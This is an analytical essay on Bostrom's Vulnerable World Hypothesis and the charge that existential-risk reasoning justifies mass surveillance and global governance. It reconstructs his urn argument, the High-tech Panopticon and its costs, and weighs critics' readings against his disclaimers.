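# Existential risk reasoning and the charge that it justifies surveillance and authoritarian government

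## What is the charge, and what background does it need?

Existential risk reasoning is the study of dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and of what people ought to do about them. It developed among philosophers in the early 2000s and deals mostly with engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. Some writers in the field have asked how much power a state, or a body with authority over states, would need to rule out such a disaster. Critics on the left and the right charge that these arguments justify mass surveillance and authoritarian government. Defenders answer that these writers work out what measures safety would require if the world were dangerous in a particular way, and leave open whether anyone should adopt those measures.

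Much of the dispute goes back to a scenario in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Everyone must wear a necklace of cameras and microphones so that software can scan for preparations for mass destruction and police can intervene. Bostrom called the device a "freedom tag" and said in a note that he meant the name to sound Orwellian. He also wrote that he was offering "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against moving in that direction.

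Some readers take the necklace for a warning, some for a piece of analysis and some for a plan, and all of them can point to Bostrom's own words. Futurism's *Big Brother*, a news report on his TED talk in Vancouver about the paper, presents him as arguing that mass surveillance "will be necessary" and refers to the system as one he is "proposing". It also quotes him telling the audience that the downsides were huge and that he was "just pointing out" that it might be the only way for people to survive. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call extreme preventive policing and widespread surveillance his "preferred solution".

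### The parties

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when he wrote the paper. He had already set out the field's standard definitions of existential risk in articles published in 2002 and 2013. When Cremer and Kemp published their criticism of him, she worked at his institute and he worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

The philosopher Émile Torres once published a book defending longtermism, but in *Against longtermism* calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) presented Torres's criticism in Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine. Torres and Cremer had different aims. Posting as CarlaZoeC on the discussion forum of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers),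 Cremer recalled wanting to start a critical discussion inside the movement, while Torres wanted to inoculate outsiders against it.

The best-known critic on the right is Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. He warns that fear of catastrophe will lead people to accept a single world state. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, wrote about the danger of lasting totalitarian rule in a volume on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited.

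### Catastrophe and the long-run future

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. A world where many people survive can also count, if it has permanently lost the chance of becoming much better. Bostrom's list, as Cremer and Kemp set it out, includes a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, and one that reaches the height of its technology in some irredeemably flawed way. A tyranny that nobody could ever end would plausibly qualify too, so people who worry about existential catastrophe have a reason, by their own definition, to worry about remedies that could lead to one.

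The word "potential" implies a judgement about what a good future is. Cremer and Kemp point out that on Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find it odd to group these together. Anyone who calls a measure necessary to prevent existential catastrophe has already taken a position on which futures are worth having, and a listener may accept the facts but reject that position.

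Bostrom uses a lower threshold for the argument about the necklace: the devastation of civilisation, which can fall far short of extinction. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts longer than a decade. He estimates that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity that the two world wars and the Spanish flu killed between them.

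Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument for it starts from the premises that far more people could live in the future than are alive now, and that their lives would matter just as much. Strong longtermists go further and hold, on Cremer and Kemp's account, that in some situations people may be morally required to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so even a very unlikely outcome can weigh heavily if the value attached to it is large enough.

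Cremer and Kemp discuss Bostrom's hypothesis and longtermism together, as parts of what they call the "techno-utopian approach", but the two are logically separate. Someone who cares only about people now alive has every reason to want to avoid the death of one in seven of them, and so has to deal with the argument about the necklace whatever they think of the far future. Even a complete refutation of that argument would give a longtermist no reason to change their mind about future generations. Anyone who objects to one view therefore needs to check whether the objection applies to the other before using it there.

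### Rule, watching and world order

Critics use "authoritarian" and "totalitarian" almost as synonyms, but political scientists usually separate them, and the difference matters for this debate. An authoritarian government keeps political power to itself. It rigs or abolishes elections and jails its opponents, but it has little interest in people who stay out of politics, and it often tolerates churches, firms and families that run their own affairs. The political scientist Juan Linz worked out the distinction in the 1960s, using Franco's Spain as his model of authoritarian government. A totalitarian government tries to bring all of life, including work, schooling, belief and private conversation, under a single ideology. It demands active support, whereas an authoritarian ruler would settle for silence. Stalin's Soviet Union is the standard example. Real regimes fall at many points between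 the two.

A ruler who uses an emergency to postpone elections is behaving in an authoritarian way, and he can do it without a surveillance necklace. Continuous monitoring of private life is more closely connected with totalitarian rule, since it would supply a means that earlier totalitarian governments had only in part, but an elected government under the control of courts could own the same equipment. Bostrom names both dangers among the possible harms of surveillance. It could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and it could allow a ruling ideology "or an intolerant majority view" to be imposed on every part of life. Since a majority could do the imposing, something close to totalitarian control might arrive without a dictator.

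Surveillance can be targeted or mass. Targeted surveillance monitors particular people or places for a stated reason. Examples are a court-ordered ankle tag for an offender and the monitoring of staff in a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. Mass surveillance covers everyone, or everyone in a large population, whether or not there are grounds to suspect them. Its most extreme form is ubiquitous surveillance, the continuous real-time monitoring of everyone. Bostrom writes that only a ubiquitous system would give civilisation a general capacity to deal with cheap means of mass destruction, but that background checks, licensing and close monitoring of synthetic DNA suppliers would give partial protection against some of them. He also describes a mixed case, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear a surveillance tag.

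Some systems are hard to classify as either mass or targeted surveillance. If every home contained a camera that the police could switch on only with a warrant, the cameras would cover everybody but the watching would be targeted. Another system might use software to examine every feed and show a human officer only the few it flags, which is roughly how Bostrom's necklace would work. This report calls a system mass surveillance if it collects from everyone, however few of the recordings a person ever sees, though a defender could say that nobody is watching the ordinary citizen. Privacy under such a system depends on rules about use, and a later government can change rules much faster than it can install cameras.

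The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as the idea of all humankind united under one common political authority. International cooperation is older in practice and requires less. Thomas Hobbes thought that individuals needed a sovereign over them to escape misery, but that states did not. He held that leagues between states were lawful and useful for as long as they lasted. Immanuel Kant wanted a federation of free republics that would secure each member's freedom without acquiring the powers of a state, and he feared that a universal monarchy would turn into a "soulless despotism". The Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is a modern example of cooperation that worked without a government above the parties.

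A world government can compel its members to comply, whereas a treaty binds the states that sign it, and in most cases a state can decline to sign. Some schemes fall in between, such as the plan that the Abbé de Saint-Pierre published in 1713, under which the princes of Europe would form a permanent congress and jointly take up arms against any member that defied its decisions. Bostrom's term "global governance" covers much of this range. He means a capacity to solve the gravest problems between states reliably, and he allows that it might rest on strong multilateral institutions or on the dominance of one superpower. Reading the term as "world government" makes his claim too narrow, while reading it as "cooperation" leaves out compulsion, since he writes that an effective institution could compel every state to do its part.

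### Four claims inside one charge

Most of the confusion comes from the word "justify". Someone who says that Bostrom's work justifies authoritarian rule may mean that he recommends it, that his argument implies it if its premises hold, that other people could misuse the argument as a pretext, or that those who share his outlook are disposed to accept such measures when somebody proposes them. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and people regularly answer one with evidence about another. For example, defenders may quote Bostrom's disclaimers, which are relevant to whether he recommends surveillance but show almost nothing about whether a government could use the paper as a pretext. Critics who bring up Stalin have the same problem, because the comparison doesn't show that any of the argument's premises are mistaken.

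We can judge whether an author *recommends* a measure from what he wrote, how he qualified it, the audience he chose and what he said when people asked him. Presentation is also evidence, since an author can steer readers by what he puts in a summary box and what he leaves to the notes. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something but may be outweighed. For example, pain relief is a pro tanto reason to take a drug, but a bad one to act on alone if the drug also damages the liver. Bostrom says that his reflections supply a pro tanto reason for strengthening surveillance and preventive policing, which is less than a recommendation but more than idle speculation.

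What an argument implies does not depend on what its author wants, since he may dislike a conclusion that his premises support or favour one that they don't. Testing the claim means checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises, then looking at the evidence for them. For the necklace, the premises concern future technology, how many people would destroy a civilisation if they could, and whether milder measures would be enough. Even if Bostrom is right about all of these, it follows only that nothing short of drastic measures would give general protection. To conclude that anyone should adopt those measures, we need a further premise that the protection would outweigh the harms, and a person could coherently hold that some kinds of safety are not worth having.

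The claim that an argument *enables misuse* is a prediction about other people. Cremer and Kemp write that the logic of protecting an immensely valuable future "could be easily co-opted", though they say that most believers have no such intention. They compare this to Marx, who never meant communism to justify brutal dictatorships. Evidence for such a prediction has to come from history and political science. It is fairly easy to show that governments exploit fear. Cremer and Kemp cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. To show that a philosophical argument makes a further difference, which is harder, one would want cases in which officials knew the argument, used it, and obtained powers that they would not have obtained otherwise. Cremer and Kemp also believe that the techno-utopian approach carries an especially high risk of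 harmful responses, but they say that they do not compare it with other approaches. Even a sound argument can be misused, because a dishonest ruler can use it as readily as a bad one.

The claim that believers are *disposed to accept* drastic measures is a psychological one, and quotations from a few prominent authors are weak evidence for it. Researchers could test it by asking longtermists, and otherwise similar people who are not longtermists, whether they would support compulsory tags or a world authority under stated conditions, and comparing the answers. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, a group that favours using technology to transform human beings, in which 90 per cent of the respondents were men. That figure describes the membership of one neighbouring movement, but doesn't show what its members would let the police do.

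What people discuss is also a poor guide to what they believe. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a magazine essay critical of Torres, complains that Torres seldom separates people's beliefs from the premises they accept for the sake of discussion. A person can reason about a world where any student can build a bomb without coming to favor more policing. Even if a study found that longtermists were readier than others to accept surveillance, it would still have to establish which came first, since people who already trust strong states may find longtermism more attractive.

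## How does the vulnerable world hypothesis lead to surveillance?

Bostrom begins with future inventions and ends with police powers. A reader can accept some of the steps in between and reject others, so it helps to have them in order:

1. Inventing things is like drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. The urn may still hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.
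2. If it does, and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.
3. The ball is deadly partly because of the world that draws it. States cannot stop every determined criminal, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and human motives vary enormously.
4. A civilisation can therefore protect itself only by halting technology or by changing at least one of those three conditions.
5. Halting technology is unrealistic and would be a disaster in itself. Nobody knows how to change human motives enough. Narrower measures, such as secrecy and deterrence, each fail against some black balls.
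6. That leaves policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and governance strong enough to bind any state.
7. Some attackers will not fear punishment and will need only ordinary materials. Police can stop them only by seeing their preparations wherever these happen, which means watching everyone.
8. A system for watching everyone takes years to build, and the danger may appear within days, so the system may have to exist first.

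Bostrom draws his pro tanto reason from this chain. He says the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

### The urn and the easy bomb

Most of the balls that people have drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and the rest are shades of grey. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball mainly to luck rather than to technology policy. He admits that the metaphor is crude, because researchers often have some idea where their work is heading, while the colour of a ball drawn from an urn is a complete surprise.

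Nick Bostrom's main illustration changes one fact about physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's version, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard sees at once that he must keep this secret, but few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret.

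Bostrom then imagines that Szilard gets nearly everything he could hope for. Einstein backs him, President Roosevelt bans nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, and the Supreme Court lets the ban stand. The secret still spreads, because some expelled physics students guess what the danger was, employees leak, spies report home, and scientists abroad make the same discovery. After a few cities are destroyed, the authorities try to confiscate glass and batteries, but glass is everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under police raids, paid informers and continuous digital monitoring. Anyone caught with prohibited materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic scenario, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

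The story's narrow point is hard to dispute. Nuclear bombs stayed out of private hands largely because fissile material is difficult to make, and governments at the time had no other safeguard ready. The story is not evidence that an equally dangerous technology remains to be discovered. It also introduces surveillance well before the surveillance necklace comes up, because the survivors end up being watched anyway, only after the disaster and in a brutal form. This makes the argument more persuasive, since the reader ends up comparing two societies under surveillance and forgets the free one.

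### The exact hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". A technology that raised the chance of devastation to one in ten would not make it "extremely likely" in this sense. A vulnerable world could still escape devastation by leaving that condition.

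The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited global governance.** No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, particularly when they think their vital security is at stake.
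- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom extends the idea down to individuals. His example is that people still commit rape and murder even though states try to prevent both.

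The 15 per cent threshold for devastation comes to about 1.2 billion deaths, based on Worldometer's 2023 population figure of 8.09 billion. The economic alternative, the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, would also be far worse than anything on record. Bostrom notes that output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. He sets the threshold below existential catastrophe because he thinks lesser disasters could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also means that the drastic measures might protect against something much less than the end of humanity.

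### Four kinds of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In the easy bomb example, hundreds of people acting independently each destroy a city, and together they devastate civilisation. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if they could spend that year making a germ that kills billions, one team would be enough to cause the devastation.

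The argument depends on how many people could carry out an attack. If $N$ people are able to, and each independently has a probability $p$ of doing so, the chance that at least one of them does is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of an attack is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand capable people, 63 per cent with a million, and above 99.99 per cent with ten million. Making a technique cheaper or simpler raises $N$ and can leave $p$ unchanged, which is why Bostrom worries so much about tools that let amateurs do what once took a laboratory. He thinks it plausible, though he offers no measurement, that no punishment would deter more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide.

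In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors with ordinary motives. The example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, partly because neither was thought able to find all of the other's missile submarines, and many strategists believe this kept the Cold War stable. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unharmed, so each would have had a reason to go first, out of fear that the other was about to. Bostrom and van der Merwe's *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version for general readers, makes the scenario worse by supposing that the weapons are also easy to hide, so neither side could trust a scheme for verifying disarmament.

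In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do a very small amount of harm for ordinary reasons, and the harm adds up to devastation without any powerful actor. One example is "worse global warming", in which fossil fuels are more plentiful, clean energy is harder to develop, and the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. The harm comes from people driving and using electricity.

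The remaining kind, Type 0, is bad luck. A technology carries a hidden risk, and even perfectly coordinated people would use it because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that sets off a process converting the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield six megatons. It yielded 15 because one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, added to the explosion.

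Only Type 1 leads directly to the necklace, because it calls for preventive policing to stop individuals before they act. Type 2a calls for global governance, in which an authority above the nuclear states could order them to dismantle their weapons and could send inspectors to check. Domestic surveillance would do little to prevent a first strike, and Bostrom concedes that it might make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxation and conscription. Type 2b also mostly calls for global governance. Emissions build up slowly, so a state can hold polluters to account afterwards and can tolerate missing a few. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an invention that made criminal enterprises far easier to expand, which states might contain only with much stronger social control.

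Neither policing nor governance does much about Type 0 vulnerabilities. More caution from the people who control the technology might help, as long as less cautious people don't get hold of it next. So Bostrom claims only that the two together would stabilise "most vulnerabilities".

Some dangers call for both surveillance and global governance. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without continuous surveillance (or something equally reliable) would endanger all the others. Bostrom writes that a state which refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. An effective global institution could then compel it to comply. This extends the argument from what a state may do to its own citizens to what outsiders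 may do to a state whose citizens have rejected surveillance.

### Why the milder measures drop out

The hypothesis predicts devastation only if technology keeps developing and the semi-anarchic condition persists. This leaves four ways to avoid it: restricting technology, or removing one of the condition's three features by changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, or governing states far more effectively. Bostrom argues that restricting technology and changing motives hold limited promise.

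Bostrom uses "technology" so broadly, covering ideas and institutions as well as machines, that halting it would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because civilisation would stagnate permanently. He does favour selective restraint. For example, he suggests that nobody should work on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper route to weapons material would do more harm than slightly cheaper nuclear power would do good. Governments and funders can also slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't solve the problem if destructive technologies permanently outpace defences.

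Changing people's motives would have to go extremely far to work against Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new black ball would be. A weapon that kills a million people per use would need about 1,200 users to reach the threshold for devastation, one that kills a hundred million would need about a dozen, and one that kills everybody would need only one. The number of attackers required thus ranges over about three orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, halving the number of available attackers covers 0.3 of an order (the logarithm of two), which is a tenth of the range. So the smaller residual would make no difference in at least nine cases out of ten.

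Attitudes matter more for the other types. The possibility of a safe first strike would be far less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, and only a few governments would need to change. Type 2b is harder because ordinary people would have to give up private gains for the common good. Bostrom guesses that half the world might take an action to save less than 1 per cent of their annual income, even if civilisation would be devastated once that many people took it. He cites the amount people give to global charity as loose support, but adds that they might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

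He then goes through narrower countermeasures and finds a hole in each:

- **Censorship** fails because someone else can make the same discovery. It can also backfire. When scientists debated whether to publish certain results on bird flu, the debate drew more attention to those results than publication might have done.
- **Access control** works when an attack needs something rare, such as enriched uranium, and fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are.
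- **Deterrence** fails against people who would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught.
- **Caution and risk assessment** help only if everyone with access to the technology is cautious, or if the assessment leads to some further measure.

These are good reasons to think that no item on the list is a general solution. But Bostrom mostly tests each measure alone, against the kind of black ball it is least suited to, and doesn't try to show that the measures would fail in combination against the most likely black balls. He even says that it might be prudent to begin with partial protection in the fields where black balls seem most likely, such as biotechnology. Someone content with good protection against the most likely dangers could stop there, because the next step is necessary only for protection against every possible black ball.

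### The High-tech Panopticon

Strong preventive policing is possible without surveillance of everyone. Police usually follow up clues such as a threat, a tip or an odd purchase. Bostrom's argument for watching everybody applies when there are no such clues, because the attacker is unknown to the police, works alone and buys nothing unusual. Bostrom and van der Merwe add that, if the technology were destructive and easy enough to use, it would be "completely unacceptable" for even a single person to evade surveillance.

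Bostrom describes a system that might meet this standard, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. Each person wears a tag that sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers, where software classifies hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, and send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles.

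The sketch also includes protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers. One suggestion, in a note, is to send anonymised footage to 100 random citizens, who would vote on whether it deserved a closer look. If at least ten voted yes, the authorities would receive the version that identifies the wearer.

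The system would stop an attack only if it could recognise the preparations. Bostrom says that this depends on how long they take, how visible they are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from harmless activity. He nevertheless finds it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could stabilise a considerable range of Type-1 vulnerabilities. Preparations for the easy bomb would be relatively simple to recognise, since few people have an innocent reason to wire up metal between sheets of glass. A biologist growing a dangerous virus might make the same hand movements as one growing a vaccine strain, in which case the cameras would help only if someone who understood the work was watching.

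Bostrom suggests that society might drift into universal monitoring as people accept one convenient form of it after another, or that a frightened government might build it in a crash programme. Governments without universal monitoring might turn to preemptive incarceration, jailing anyone who, judging by unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At exactly 1 per cent, 99 of every 100 prisoners would be innocent. Bostrom predicts that, after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If his figure of one plotter per million people were right and the indicators caught all of them, the prisons would hold about 800,000 innocent people.

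Bostrom also mentions a milder policy that would only bar people under weak suspicion from accessing dangerous materials. Still, the comparison with incarceration offers a kind of liberal defence of the surveillance necklace, because a state that can see what people are doing has less reason to imprison them as a precaution.

### Does the cost claim hold?

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about US$140, the whole world could be continuously monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is hypothetical, and he gives no breakdown of it. The world's population in 2019, when the paper appeared, was 7.81 billion according to Worldometer, so monitoring everyone at that price would cost $1.09 trillion a year.

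The claim that the bill is under 1 per cent of world output was true for 2019 at purchasing power parity, which corrects for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries, but false at market exchange rates, the other standard measure. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output that year at $140.6 trillion at purchasing power parity and $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the bill 0.78 per cent of the first figure and 1.24 per cent of the second. An earlier World Bank estimate of $133 trillion at purchasing power parity gives 0.82 per cent.

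Market rates are the better guide to hardware costs, because countries buy cameras, chips and data storage on world markets, while purchasing power parity better fits officers' local wages. By 2025, a charge of $140 is below 1 per cent of output per head on either measure. Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025), which uses IMF projections, gives output per head of $14,554 at market rates and 25,955 international dollars at purchasing power parity, so the charge is 0.96 per cent of the first and 0.54 per cent of the second. Part of the change since 2019 is inflation, however, which would presumably raise the cost of the system too.

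The cost would also be a larger share of output in poor countries than the world average suggests. In a country that produced $1,000 a head, $140 a head would be 14 per cent of national output. Since one unmonitored country could be enough to let a pandemic start, rich states would have to pay for surveillance in poor ones or force them to find the money. Bostrom suggests that the system might save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons, but he gives no estimate of the savings. On the evidence he offers, the world as a whole could afford the necklace at his assumed price, but it remains unclear whether anyone could run it at that price.

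### Why build it before the danger appears?

Bostrom takes seriously the objection that governments could wait to build a surveillance system until a black ball turns up, so that nobody has to live under surveillance if no black ball appears. He replies that building the system at that point could take too long.

Bostrom's main evidence for global governance is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the danger, and saved money, by scrapping most of their weapons. By his estimate, the world spent more than ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. States need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it, win over opponents at home and set up institutions, and by the time the last country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. He also mentions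 a counterexample, the successful treaty on the ozone layer.

In discussing policing, Bostrom imagines a biology laboratory that publishes a paper in *Science*. A week later, a blogger in search of readers explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might then have only days or even hours to act, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore considers developing the capacity for surveillance in advance and leaving most of it unused until an emergency.

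This is what Bostrom means by "turnkey totalitarianism", a system built for a limited purpose that a later ruler could switch to total control. The phrase is older than his paper. The digital-rights group EFF (2012) quoted a *Wired* article about a new data centre for the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, in which a former agency official held his thumb and forefinger close together and told the reporter that the country was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state". Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, who argued against the agency's bulk collection of communications metadata in a 2013 piece for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Sanchez worried that a surveillance architecture, even after years of scrupulous use, would be hard to dismantle and "too potent a tool of control" in the wrong hands.

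Bostrom accepts that building such a system creates that risk even if nobody intends to use it for totalitarian rule. He gives three replies. Designers could try to spread control among several independent parties, an idea he calls structured transparency. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, so the overall risk of totalitarian rule could fall. And even if the risk rose, it might be worth accepting in exchange for general protection. The second reply works only if the careful project replaces the panicked one. A frightened government might instead keep the tags people already wear and remove the safeguards.

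A system on standby also protects against less than the argument for building it suggests. Somebody has to notice the danger, understand it and order the system turned on before the first attacker acts. That might be possible in the blogger's case, where the warning is public and the preparations take time. But if the first sign of a black ball is an attack, a dormant system gives no protection from it, and if one attack can kill billions, turning the system on afterwards may be too late. Full protection against the worst Type-1 cases would require the cameras to be running already, with officers looking for a weapon they don't yet know about.

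## Did Bostrom recommend surveillance or only analyse it?

Bostrom never says in the paper whether a government should build the surveillance necklace. He says in the main text of five sections, from the opening to the conclusions, that he has not settled whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable on balance. He repeats this so often that he probably expected people to misread him.

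Bostrom is blunt when he recommends something. He tells researchers and funders "don't work on laser isotope separation, don't work on bioweapons", and tells them to boost technologies that mainly protect people. He gives no such instruction about surveillance, but describes what a general defence against black balls would require.

### More than a hypothetical

Bostrom gives a reason to favour surveillance in the world as it is now. He writes that the protection which comprehensive surveillance and global governance would offer is "a considerable reason in favor of bringing about those conditions", and adds that people who take this reason into account should view policies that strengthen these capacities more favourably than they otherwise would have. His defenders usually say that the argument is conditional: if the world is vulnerable, then protecting it takes drastic measures. Anyone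 could accept that conditional without changing their mind about a single law, but Bostrom also makes a claim about how people should judge policies now.

Suppose a legislator is exactly undecided about a bill that would help the police detect preparations for mass murder. If she accepts Bostrom's argument and learns nothing else, she should now vote for the bill. He has given her a reason to do so, even if she doesn't believe the hypothesis is true. But he hasn't told her that the bill is good, and she may have overlooked some harm that outweighs everything else.

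How much this reason counts depends on how likely the hypothesis is. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, but in the same sentence he says it would be unreasonable "to be at all confident that VWH is false". By this standard, even a reader who gave the hypothesis a one-in-five chance would be unreasonable, because they would be fairly confident that it was false. So he can't think the reason is negligible, though he declines to say whether it outweighs the reasons against.

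He does limit what the reason supports. It favours the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority of the population very strongly disapproves of, and it favours other police powers only so far as they help to create that one. A law that let officers follow protesters would get no support from the argument. (The limit applies to the argument, of course, and a camera bought to catch bomb-makers can film a protest too.)

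Bostrom's point about timing makes the conditional reading harder to defend. If governments could wait until someone drew a black ball, a person could agree with everything in the paper and still oppose any surveillance today. But he thinks waiting might be fatal, so people may have to decide whether to build the system before they know whether the world is vulnerable. The condition "if the world is vulnerable" is then much less reassuring to anyone who fears the system, because construction could begin before anyone had shown that the condition holds.

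### Where he takes sides

Bostrom is neutral about the overall balance of reasons in the actual world, but he does reach a verdict within some of his scenarios. The clearest case is a germ that one person could release to kill billions. There he writes that it "would be unacceptable if even a single state" failed to set up continuous surveillance, or another measure that would prevent malicious use almost perfectly, and he calls a state that refuses surveillance "delinquent".

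Bostrom would not say "unacceptable" if he were only giving a reason that other reasons might outweigh. He considers a country whose constitution protects privacy, weighs that right against billions of deaths, and decides against the right. This is a conditional recommendation, the nearest he comes to endorsing compulsory surveillance. It falls far short of recommending surveillance for the world we live in, where nobody is known to have a germ that could kill billions. Many people who detest surveillance would probably agree with him about the scenario. He relies on this himself, writing that even those who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably favour a large increase if it were truly necessary to prevent "occasional region-wide destruction".

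Bostrom writes that the global capacity he has in mind need not include the ability to stabilise the world "using only fully legitimate means". As far as the hypothesis is concerned, he continues, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a scheme on everybody else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He is listing what the hypothesis by itself gives people a reason to want, and he says in the same paragraph that other capacities may be attractive for other reasons. Quoted alone, the passage sounds like permission for conquest, but leaving legitimacy out of this analysis does not imply that he favours illegitimate means.

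Still, the argument can settle little by itself. If avoiding devastation were all that mattered, a treaty between democracies and the rule of one armed empire would be equally good, provided that both worked. Anyone who treated the paper as a complete guide to policy would have to accept that conclusion, but Bostrom tells readers not to treat it that way.

The sentence hardest to reconcile with neutrality comes near the end, where Bostrom discusses a surveillance system kept on standby. Even if building it increased the risk of totalitarian rule, he writes, "it might be worth accepting that risk" to gain general protection against cheap means of mass destruction, and he adds in brackets "or for the sake of other benefits" that very effective surveillance and policing could bring. The other benefits he names elsewhere include less crime and more trust between strangers, which are much weaker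 reasons to risk tyranny than saving civilisation. The "might" keeps this short of a recommendation, and he may have meant the bracket only for completeness. But a writer as worried about tyranny as about black balls would be unlikely to add it so casually.

### How much he says about the harms

Before he turns to policing, Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides", partly because people already know them well. He warns readers not to take his silence to mean that the objections are weak. He later covers the harms in a six-sentence paragraph. Constant monitoring, he writes, could help despots and intolerant majorities. It could also make people guarded and conventional, afraid to say anything that might provoke an outrage mob or damage their careers. He adds that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology or a special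 interest captured it, people might never get to try an alternative. People might also see it as less legitimate than their own state, and it could drift away from the public interest.

The next paragraph has five sentences on the side benefits, including milder criminal penalties, fewer wars, lower military spending and perhaps more money for the global poor. The harms get about twice as much space, but both discussions are brief. Most of the paper is about the danger from technology, with named scenarios and a good deal of nuclear history.

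Some of Bostrom's most alarming thoughts about the remedy are in the endnotes. In one, he considers whether rulers might kill a large part of their own populations if a centralised AI police force could suppress all resistance and robots could replace the workers. He thinks the incentive would probably weaken in such a world, since rulers would be secure and rich. In another, he writes that leaders with powerful surveillance might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions.

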